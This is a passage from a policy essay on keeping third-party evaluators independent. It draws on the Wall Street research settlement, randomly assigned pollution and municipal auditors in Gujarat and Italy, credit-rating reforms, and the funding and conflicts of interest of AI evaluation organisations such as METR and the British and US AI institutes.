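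The timing makes it hard to credit the settlement with all of this. The ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations, which had once reached 35 to 1, fell steadily from mid-2000 to 3 to 1 by June 2003. That was several months before the court approved the settlement and about a year before the banks had to deliver any independent research. Technology shares had crashed in the meantime, which would have made analysts more pessimistic anyway. In May 2002 the SEC had also approved industry-wide rules that stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports. The studies themselves include the caveat that other factors could have contributed.

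Comparing the settlement banks with other firms helps somewhat to isolate the settlement's effect, because the crash and the new rules affected all of them. One study in GAO's review found that analysts at the settlement banks began to issue negative recommendations much more often than analysts at the next ten largest brokerages. This suggests a cause particular to those banks, but it could have been the public scandal as well as the settlement's terms. The settlement banks may also have had more bias to correct.

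*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared recommendations by American and foreign analysts whose banks were involved in mergers. Over the 180 days around the announcement of a deal, optimism fell significantly more among American analysts than among foreign ones. The results for the 90 days before the announcement were mixed. The foreign comparison helps rule out worldwide market changes as the cause, but it can't separate the settlement's effects from those of other American reforms.

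The influence of banking clients also seems to have survived in new forms. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 "top picks", the shares analysts name as their best ideas, from 113 brokerages between 1999 and 2016. Top picks were more likely than ordinary "buy" recommendations to be shares in banking clients, but they were also better investments. Analysts may know more about their banks' clients, so a tie to a company can make research both more favourable and more accurate.

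None of these results isolates the effect of the $432.5 million spent on independent research. The separation rules are more likely to have reduced bias, because they applied directly to the analysts whose recommendations changed, but even those rules did not reliably make the research more accurate. An official at an investment firm told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better, which matches most of the evidence.

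### The end of the settlement in 2025

Some of the separation rules outlasted the research fund by 16 years. Under Addendum A, the regulators were expected to relax the rules after five years unless the SEC thought this was against the public interest. In 2010 the court removed several that industry-wide regulation already covered, including the bans on bankers influencing analysts' pay and on analysts soliciting business. It kept the physical separation, the protection of research budgets and the chaperone requirement. Posner notes that the court refused a proposal to let bankers ask analysts about market trends without a chaperone.

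In June and December 2025 the remaining banks asked the court to end the rest of the settlement. They argued that FINRA's Rule 2241, adopted in 2015, now managed the same conflicts across the industry, and that stricter rules for a few banks added costs without protecting investors. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks' examples included rules that stopped a banker from asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or from listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers.

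The SEC consented to the change on 5 December, stating that it was in the public interest (SEC (2025)), and the court later approved it. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025) called the requirements outdated and costly and said that ending them would improve the supply of research.

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, objected in a Wall Street Journal article headlined "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". He defended the chaperones in particular and considered the remaining regulation inadequate. He had thought the settlement too weak from the start, telling Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* in 2003 that it meant little without a complete separation of research from investment banking.

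Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, answered him in *Time to Move On*. Cook argued that the settlement was always meant to be temporary and that Rule 2241 applies to more than 250 firms beyond the few remaining settlement banks. The rule still bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, and requires barriers between the departments. Firms can use chaperones where they see a need. Two senior SEC officials sided with Cook. The lawyer Steven Lofchie added in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* that the regulators had imposed the original terms in haste, without public comment or an analysis of their costs.

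Cook's main example concerns a company that planned to go public in 2014. Levitt had cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly helped that firm compete for the company's business. Cook replied that analysts at several settlement banks did the same, so the settlement had not prevented it. This is weaker evidence against the settlement than it seems, because the court had removed its ban on soliciting business four years earlier. The FINRA rules that replaced the ban didn't stop the analysts.

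Cook is more persuasive on the unfairness of two sets of rules, since an investor deserves the same protection whichever firm writes the report. But regulators could also have ended the difference by extending the chaperone requirement to every firm. In 2012, GAO had recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to apply the settlement's remaining terms to the whole industry, and the SEC had agreed.

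It is too early to know whether Levitt's fear was justified, but the fear can be tested cleanly because the settlement banks have lost their chaperones while the other firms' rules have stayed the same. If recommendations for banking clients become more favourable at the settlement banks than at those other firms over the next few years, the chaperones were probably useful.

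## Letting a public body or a lottery assign the evaluator

The 2003 settlement stopped the banks from choosing their research providers, but each bank could still veto a proposed consultant, and the research was about other companies. An evaluator that judges the company paying for its work needs stronger protection. A public body can provide it by assigning the evaluator, or by drawing one at random, so that the assessed party has no say. Regulators have tried this for audits of factory pollution in India and town accounts in Italy. In the United States, Congress considered it for credit ratings, while the SEC relied on a weaker measure that gave rating agencies access to data on deals they had not been hired to rate.

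### Why the choice matters more than the bill

In the first example of the cost of candour, a frank report cost an evaluator 2.4 million dollars in expected income. It would lose the same amount if the lab paid through a central fund but still chose the evaluator. If the lab pays directly but a lottery picks each year's evaluator from ten candidates, this year's evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of the next contract whatever it writes, so a frank report doesn't reduce its expected income from future assignments.

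A central fund still helps, because a lab that pays its evaluator directly can dispute a bill or quietly add a reward for a favorable report. But if the fund lets the lab choose the evaluator, the lab can still shop for a lenient one.

In an assignment scheme, a public body first approves a pool of evaluators with the right skills and no disqualifying ties. It sets the fee in advance, high enough to cover proper work, so that nobody wins a contract by skimping on the work. Then it draws an evaluator from the pool at random. Afterwards someone else does a backcheck, repeating part of the evaluation without warning.

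A plain lottery gives evaluators little reason to do excellent work, which was also a weakness of the 2003 settlement. The public body can correct this by weighting the draw, so that an evaluator's chance of selection is its quality score divided by the sum of all the scores. Three evaluators with scores of 3, 2 and 1 would have chances of 50%, 33% and 17%. The scores should come from backchecks and outside reviewers. If they included the labs' satisfaction, the labs would regain some of their power to choose the evaluator.

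### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence for assignment comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their licence for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

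Even so, the state's pollution regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. They drew an auditor at random for each plant in the new group, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year,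 the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old group so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both arrangements.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

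| Result | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new arrangement therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the backchecks found.

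In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. This guards against the possibility that the new scheme looked better than it was because honest auditors were keener to join it. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new arrangement. The gap between auditors' readings and backchecks also narrowed within firms, although that estimate is less precise.

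In the second year the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They measured how far each auditor's readings differed from the backchecks, in standard deviations, and averaged the differences across pollutants. They kept the average fee at 45,000 rupees per audit, but paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Reported pollution in the new group fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors report more honestly still. But every auditor in the new group became eligible at once, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how readings would have changed without the bonus.

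About six months after the last audits, plants in the new group were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old group had a large influence on the average, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

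The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and remained above the limits. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest AI evaluation may likewise change a lab's behaviour only if someone will act on it.

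Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the estimates depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of the costs of cutting pollution.

### What the lottery contributed

The Gujarat experiment cannot show what random assignment achieves by itself, because the plants in the new group got the lottery, the central fund, the higher fee and the backchecks together. The sample was too small to test each measure separately. The measures also probably depend on one another. An auditor who faced no backchecks could take the higher fee and still report invented numbers. If plants chose their own auditors, an auditor caught by a backcheck might still profit, since plants would seek out someone with a reputation for leniency.

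Italy provides a closer test of the lottery. Mayors and town councils used to choose the professionals who audited their accounts. A 2011 law replaced that choice with a random draw but left the auditors' duties largely unchanged. *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. When an auditor's three-year term ends, the local office of the Interior Ministry holds a public session at which a computer draws three names from a regional list. The first person drawn gets the job, and the other two are reserves in case that person declines or has a conflict. The old terms ended at different times between 2012 and 2015, so economists could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so.

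*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the draw cut auditors' ties to mayors. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share living in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because towns collected more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

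Vannutelli also found that finances improved more in towns whose last hand-picked auditor was in a first term than in towns where that auditor was in a second. First-term auditors were still hoping for reappointment, so they had more to lose by annoying the mayor. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits what the formula for the cost of candour predicts.

Barone and colleagues studied the same reform and found the opposite effect on budgets. Reported surpluses fell by 34 to 42 euros per resident, and they attribute the drop to auditors no longer approving flattering figures. In central and southern Italy, the accounts also showed fewer signs of made-up figures, judged by how often each digit from 1 to 9 came first in a number.

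The two studies probably disagree because they used different comparison groups. Barone and colleagues included towns in self-governing regions that had not adopted the lottery, and comparisons with those towns account for most of the estimated fall in surpluses. When they compared only towns that adopted the lottery at different times, the estimates ranged from a fall of 12 euros to a rise of 13, depending on how long an auditor had to be in office to count. Vannutelli excluded the self-governing regions because they set their own budget rules, which makes the finding of higher surpluses more convincing. The drop in signs of invented figures could still be real, since a town can improve its finances and also report them more honestly.

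Even the Italian evidence does not completely isolate the effect of the lottery, because almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list after the reform, making up about 60% of the pool. In small towns, these newcomers produced most of the improvement. But larger towns, which could receive only experienced auditors, improved as well. Italy got these results without Gujarat's backchecks or accuracy bonuses, so assigning auditors appears to be worthwhile even where the rest of Gujarat's package is impractical.

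This arrangement can also be hard to keep in place. In December 2019, during negotiations over the national budget, Italy's large cities won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota to assign rating agencies to structured products, the class of securities that includes CDOs. Asset Securitization Report's *Open Conflict*, a 2012 trade press article, describes a board made up mostly of investors, with one member from the issuers, one from the rating agencies and one independent. The board would have randomly assigned an agency to produce each product's initial rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating but would no longer have chosen the agency.

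The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, replaced the plan with a study. It directed the SEC to set up an assignment system afterwards, using Franken's version unless another would serve investors better. But it let the SEC decide whether such a rule was necessary or appropriate.

The SEC's staff delivered the study in December 2012. Their main objection was that the plan would not end ratings shopping, because an issuer that disliked its assigned rating could hire other agencies and advertise their higher grades. A rating industry veteran told Asset Securitization Report that if the board assigned a little-known newcomer, the issuer would probably go to Moody's, S&P and Fitch anyway. The staff also worried that some agencies would decline to join the pool, and that the market might work much as before even if most joined.

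These objections support a stricter plan more than they support leaving the choice with issuers. An investor who saw one assigned rating beside two purchased ones would at least have a rating from an agency the issuer had not picked. The plan would have been stronger if regulators had counted only the assigned rating when setting capital requirements, because issuers would then have had less reason to buy a flattering one.

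The study weighed two alternatives to assignment, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC could strengthen Rule 17g-5, which was meant to encourage ratings from agencies that issuers had not hired, or it could find another payment model that rewarded accuracy. The staff chose none of the three options and recommended a roundtable to discuss them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that some investors and rating agencies supported assignment, but most companies in the securitisation market opposed it.

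The SEC did not set up an assignment system. The companies that would have lost the power to choose an agency were well organised and opposed the change, and the law let the SEC avoid a decision. When senators from both parties later asked why the SEC had not reshaped the business, an advisory committee backed three milder proposals. Financial Advisor's *Bond Market's Toughest Problems Go Unresolved* lists them as more disclosure by the agencies, more information about how issuers choose them, and a bondholder vote to approve the issuer's choice. Such a vote would let investors reject a bad agency, but the issuer would still decide which agency they voted on.

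### Opening the data to agencies no one hired

Rule 17g-5 was meant to expose ratings shopping while still letting issuers choose their agency. The SEC amended it in 2009, with effect from June 2010. An issuer that gives information about a structured product to the agency it hires must make the same information available to every other recognised agency. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) explains that the hired agency must keep a password-protected list of the deals it is rating, which other agencies can use for free. For each deal, the list shows the issuer, the type of product, the date work began and the address of the website where the issuer has posted its data.

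The idea was that a rival could study the data and publish an unsolicited rating, so an issuer that shopped for an undeserved AAA would risk being publicly contradicted.

By the spring of 2012, Asset Securitization Report could find only about half a dozen public disagreements, all of them commentaries rather than full ratings. Fitch had published four, and Moody's and S&P one each. Even these owed little to the rule, since Moody's and S&P had used only public information, and in Fitch's latest case Credit Suisse had hired and paid the agency before dropping it from the deal. Ten years after the rule took effect, the SEC had not been able to identify any unsolicited rating produced under it, according to Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* (2020). Intralinks sells data rooms that issuers use to comply with the rule, so it had no obvious reason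 to understate its success.

The main reason is that nobody paid for the work. The head of structured finance at one of the three big agencies dismissed the idea by saying, "We have other work to do." Rating a complex security takes weeks of skilled labour, and for a pool of commercial mortgages an agency may have to visit properties that account for up to 65% of the money lent.

An agency that criticises a deal could also lose future business. Suppose a full rating takes 200,000 dollars of staff time, and publishing a harsh one adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing an issuer worth 1 million dollars. The unsolicited rating then costs the agency an expected 400,000 dollars and earns it nothing. A grant for the staff time would cover only half of that, because the issuer would still choose whom to hire next.

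The rule's conditions made the problem worse. According to the compliance company DFIN (2023), an agency that looks up data more than ten times in a year must rate at least 10% of the securities it examines. The SEC wanted to stop agencies from browsing out of curiosity, but many avoided the websites altogether. Some also feared that an issuer would sue them for revealing confidential data if they properly explained a critical rating, although a lawyer who worked on such deals thought this risk was exaggerated.

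The rule has had some benefits. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*, Kevin Duignan, then head of structured finance at Fitch, said agencies now knew they were all getting the same information. The possibility of an unsolicited rating might also deter some ratings shopping even if nobody publishes one, though issuers have little reason to fear something that has not happened in a decade. In a 2024 filing, the SEC still justified the rule by the "potential issuance" of unsolicited ratings.

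AI evaluators might make better use of such a rule. Donors already pay METR to examine labs that pay it nothing, so it could afford work that a rating agency would refuse. A rule for AI could require labs to give every approved evaluator the same models and documents they give the one they prefer, without requiring evaluators to produce a set number of reports in return. Evaluators without donors would still need money for the work and protection from retaliation, so open access would supplement assignment rather than replace it.

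### Assignment for AI labs

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms shared the work in the first year, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators are more specialised. A team that is good at finding security holes may know nothing about biological viruses, so a single lottery would often pick a team without the right expertise. A public body would need a separate pool of evaluators for each kind of risk, and some pools might contain only two or three organisations.

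Assignment can work with a pool as small as two, because each evaluator is safer when the lab cannot choose between them. But the public body should not add weak candidates to make the lottery look fairer. In a later version of the Italian study, Vannutelli found that independent auditors improved towns' finances more when they had more expertise. If there is only one competent evaluator, appointing it directly for a fixed term would be better than drawing a less competent one.

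Labs will reasonably want some say over who handles their secrets, but letting them reject even one or two evaluators can defeat the purpose of a lottery. Suppose a pool contains five evaluators, two of them lenient. A fair draw picks a lenient one 40% of the time. If the lab can reject one name and have another drawn, the chance rises to 70%, and with two rejections it reaches 90%. The public body should therefore settle security clearances and any objections before the draw. Clearing the whole pool in advance would also avoid a delay of weeks or months once a model was ready for testing.

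Backchecks would be harder than in Gujarat. An auditor who falsified ten reports, each with an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, would have an 89% chance of facing at least one. An AI evaluator might write only two major reports a year, and if it falsified both, its chance at the same rate would be 36%. The public body would have to recheck about two-thirds of its reports to raise that to 89%. This is affordable if each backcheck repeats only the few tests that mattered most to the conclusion. The lab would also need to keep an exact copy of the tested model, because it may have changed the public version since.

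Gujarat's accuracy bonus would need changing as well. It rewarded auditors for matching the backcheck, which makes sense when two people are measuring emissions from the same chimney. But an AI evaluator that finds a working way around a model's safeguards is right even if the second team doesn't find it. The evaluator should never lose money for such a finding, but it should lose money for missing a weakness that the second team finds with similar time and access.

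The most serious problem is that a lab can obstruct an evaluator it did not choose. It can send passwords late, supply an older model or make its best-informed employees unavailable. Duignan told Asset Securitization Report that a rating agency's work is easier when the issuer has hired it, because the two sides talk regularly. METR's access to Anthropic depends on the same kind of cooperation. An assigned evaluator could be freer to criticise a lab but learn less about it.

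A partial remedy is for the lab to give the assigned evaluator at least the models, documents and computing power that it gives any evaluator it picks itself. Requiring the lab to share every conversation as well would probably be a mistake. Under Rule 17g-5, issuers had to share whatever they told one agency with all the others at the same time, and a manager at the mortgage company Redwood Trust said this had nearly ended conversations with agencies. An evaluator should also publish its requests and the lab's refusals, as Transluce plans to do, and date them so readers can see whether the lab was slow.

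A log can embarrass an uncooperative lab but cannot force it to cooperate. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants, so factories had reason to let in an auditor they didn't want. Labs currently choose whether to admit evaluators and could refuse one picked by lottery. Assignment would be much stronger under a law like the Illinois audit statute, if the state assigned the auditors and treated missing evidence as a failed audit. The law should also count only the assigned report towards compliance. Otherwise a lab could commission a friendlier second opinion, as the SEC's staff expected bond issuers to do.

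Until then, labs could agree by contract to let an outside body draw their evaluators by lot for several years. A lab that joined would give up the power to replace an evaluator that criticizes it, which is more convincing than a promise to respect the evaluator's independence. Such commitments can weaken, as they did in Italy's cities, so the contract should require a lab to give a year's public notice before leaving and to accept any evaluator drawn during that year.

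## Donations, government budgets and levies

Even when a lottery assigns evaluators to labs, someone has to pay for the work. Donors, governments and industry-wide funds can pay instead of the lab. None of them has to keep paying indefinitely, so an evaluator that takes no fee from the lab can still lose funding for being frank. The risk depends on who can withdraw the money, how much notice they must give and whether an unwelcome report could lead them to withdraw it.

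| Source of money | Who can cut it | How quickly | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Each donor | When a grant runs out, or at once if the donor goes bankrupt | New priorities, lost wealth, dislike of the findings |
| Government budget | Ministers or the legislature | Usually at the next yearly budget | A change of government, a need to save money, a wish to attract labs |
| Voluntary industry fund | Each contributing lab | At its next contribution | Dislike of the findings, lower profits, rivals that pay nothing |
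| Levy (a compulsory charge on an industry) | The authority that approves the budget, or the legislature | At the next yearly budget, or when a repeal takes effect | Lobbying by the payers, hostility to regulation |

### The 2026 map of funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides the broadest evidence on who pays for AI evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents that labs publish with new models to describe what the models can do and how they were tested. It matches each of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

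Labs ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the remaining 166 or so, slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different labs' cards, and some receive money from labs whose models they help evaluate.

A few charities, companies and governments recur as funders of these evaluators. The funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders had chosen evaluators at random.

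The map can't include undisclosed funding, or tests that labs left out of their cards. A count also gives a one-day test the same weight as a two-month investigation, so the 68% does not measure how heavily labs relied on their own results.

Having many donors does little to protect an evaluator if they would all leave for the same reason. Suppose five donors each provide a fifth of an evaluator's income, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If they decide independently, the evaluator has less than a 1% chance of losing three or more of them in the same year. If they all follow the same adviser or depend on the same company for their wealth, and so would all leave together, it has a 10% chance of losing all its income that year.

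AI safety research lost grants for reasons unrelated to its findings when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at roughly 32 million dollars a year. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated, said it would return a 1.25 million dollar grant from FTX's foundation because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors.

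The same article estimates that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. The estimate is rough and covers many kinds of research, so evaluators may depend on Coefficient Giving more or less than the field as a whole does.

### What donors pay for

METR says its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The office helps enforce the EU's AI law.

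METR's first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about 38 million dollars for a joint programme with the research institute RAND, including about 17 million for METR. A grant of this size can protect an evaluator for years if the donors pay it in advance, since they cannot take the money back over one report. The protection weakens as the evaluator nears the point of needing a renewal.

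METR used to be willing to accept gifts from lab employees, which its founder cited in a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, as an example of its conflicting incentives. Its policy at the time excluded gifts from senior decision-makers and kept lab employees' gifts below half of its funding. Even within that limit, METR could have lost almost half its income by angering the staff of the labs it assessed.

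METR has since banned such gifts. It probably loses some donations as a result, because lab employees are among the people most likely to have both the money and the wish to support AI safety. The ban does not mention former employees or outside investors, who can own just as many shares.

Restrictions on how an evaluator uses a gift can also affect its independence. METR's *Why donate?* explains that gifts made through every.org reach METR in unrestricted batches, so these donors can't direct their money towards or away from a particular test.

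Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, discloses more about its dependence on a single donor than METR does. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and size of every donation of at least 70,000 dollars. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch 8.5 million dollars in April 2025, 2.7 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, and 22.7 million in October 2026. METR's list of supporters gives names without amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR would have to dismiss staff if one of them stopped giving. Donor-funded evaluators should publish amounts as well as names.

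Donors also influence which risks evaluators study. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for work on capability evaluations because it thought they were not on track to play the role people expected. It was thinking of labs' promises to pause training or add safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability. Those promises depend on accurate tests, so funding this work made sense. But an evaluator that wanted to study a different problem, such as whether a model treats job applicants fairly, would have needed another funder.

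Some donors pay for work that a government needs. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force to test models for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office. The aim was to have results before the office's new powers took effect in August. Donors can move faster than a government that must run a tender. But if a regulator can enforce part of a law only because a charity paid for the tests, enforcement could weaken when the charity's priorities change.

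In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, and it wants AI evaluation to model itself on larger, established industries. There is a good case for this, since a donor who pays for the evaluation of a profitable company's product gives that company a free service. That money could have funded work that no company would buy, such as research on better tests.

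### Donors and staff with ties to labs

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator doesn't become independent just because a lab's investors fund it through a charity. He examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the open letter on embedded evaluators. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

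One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight. Guidelight's biography of Hedley, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes jobs as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and as AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman relied heavily on AI to chart many more such connections and asked readers to report mistakes, so the chart is best treated as a list of leads to check.

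Gyges reports that METR's recent funding included 10 million dollars from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's public list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, although the list is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

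At least two early investors in Anthropic have links to METR's funding, though they may no longer own their shares. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Tallinn.

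METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. METR's staff list includes Tom Cunningham. He joined from OpenAI, according to Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

These ties could matter even if no donor contacts an evaluator about a report. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $2 million a year and owns $500 million of shares in a lab. A critical report that lowers the share price by 1% costs the donor $5 million, as much as two and a half years of gifts. An evaluator that knows this may expect a frank report to reduce its chance of another grant. The donor may want frank reports, since many early investors in Anthropic invested because they were worried about AI. But the evaluator cannot be sure which motive will guide the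 donor's decision about renewing the grant.

Investors can have similar interests. Bak-Coleman's follow-up notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it could benefit from a report that made its rival OpenAI look bad, so the pressure would favour a harsh report rather than a mild one. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

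METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics had noticed that a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well placed to evaluate models. Others involved in the Forum referred Bak-Coleman to its disclosure standard, AEF-1, which he considers full of loopholes.

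METR's reply on funding addresses the charge that labs pay it directly, but not the concern about donors who own shares in labs. The reply about Christiano is stronger, though it also matters when the discussions about the board seat began. The field's small size is a reason to tolerate some ties, but not to let people make judgements that their own ties could affect.

Bak-Coleman proposes judging evaluators by a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, every METR report on Anthropic should mention the donors' investments in the lab. The investments do not prove that METR softened its assessments, and its autumn reports on Anthropic were frank. Readers could look for favouritism by comparing how METR treats labs whose shares its donors own with how it treats other labs,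 but this is harder because METR chose not to invite comparisons between companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

A donor with shares in a lab could remove much of the conflict of interest by making a single five-year grant and letting someone with no stake in any lab decide whether to renew it. The evaluator would then have nothing to gain by protecting the donor's investment.

### Government evaluators

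Governments can pay evaluators from taxes, so that evaluators don't rely on fees from labs or on donors who own shares in them. In late 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government-funded institute to evaluate AI.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, grew out of a taskforce to which the government had committed 100 million pounds. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Treasury sets the department's spending limits for several years at a time, and Parliament approves the money each year. Ministers decide how much of it goes to the institute, so they could shrink the institute without a new law.

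The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Its funding depends on Congress's annual spending bills. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, less than METR's share of the Audacious Project money. The commerce secretary can also change CAISI's priorities between budgets.

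Both governments changed their institutes' direction in 2025. In February, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute CAISI, also dropping "Safety". CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American companies. In September, CAISI published an evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones.

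The DeepSeek findings may well be correct. Ministers can most easily influence the choice of subject, and an institute that depends on their goodwill may avoid subjects they dislike even if it never alters a result. Its staff can't always prevent this, but they can publish a yearly work plan and say who asked for each change to it.

Ministers who fund evaluators may also want things from the labs being evaluated. On the day Britain renamed its institute, the department that runs it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A department trying to attract a lab's investment has a reason to worry about what its own evaluators write. It would be safer to give the institute a separate budget line, fixed for several years, and a director whom ministers can dismiss only for stated reasons.

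A secure budget does not guarantee access to models. Brundage and colleagues name both institutes among the small number of bodies that assess frontier AI, in a system where a few developers take part voluntarily. Civil servants therefore also risk losing access by being candid. A lab cannot stop their salaries, but it can delay or withhold its next model, and an institute with nothing to test will struggle to defend its budget.

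The limits of voluntary access became clear when a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about METR's report on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, for the same reasons that Anthropic had redacted it, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusion that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

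A private nonprofit had therefore seen evidence that was unavailable to a committee of elected politicians. Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable, and sharing the documents with a public institute with security-cleared staff would be safer than sharing them with a committee. But the institute would also need a legal right to see them, because otherwise the lab would decide whether to share them.

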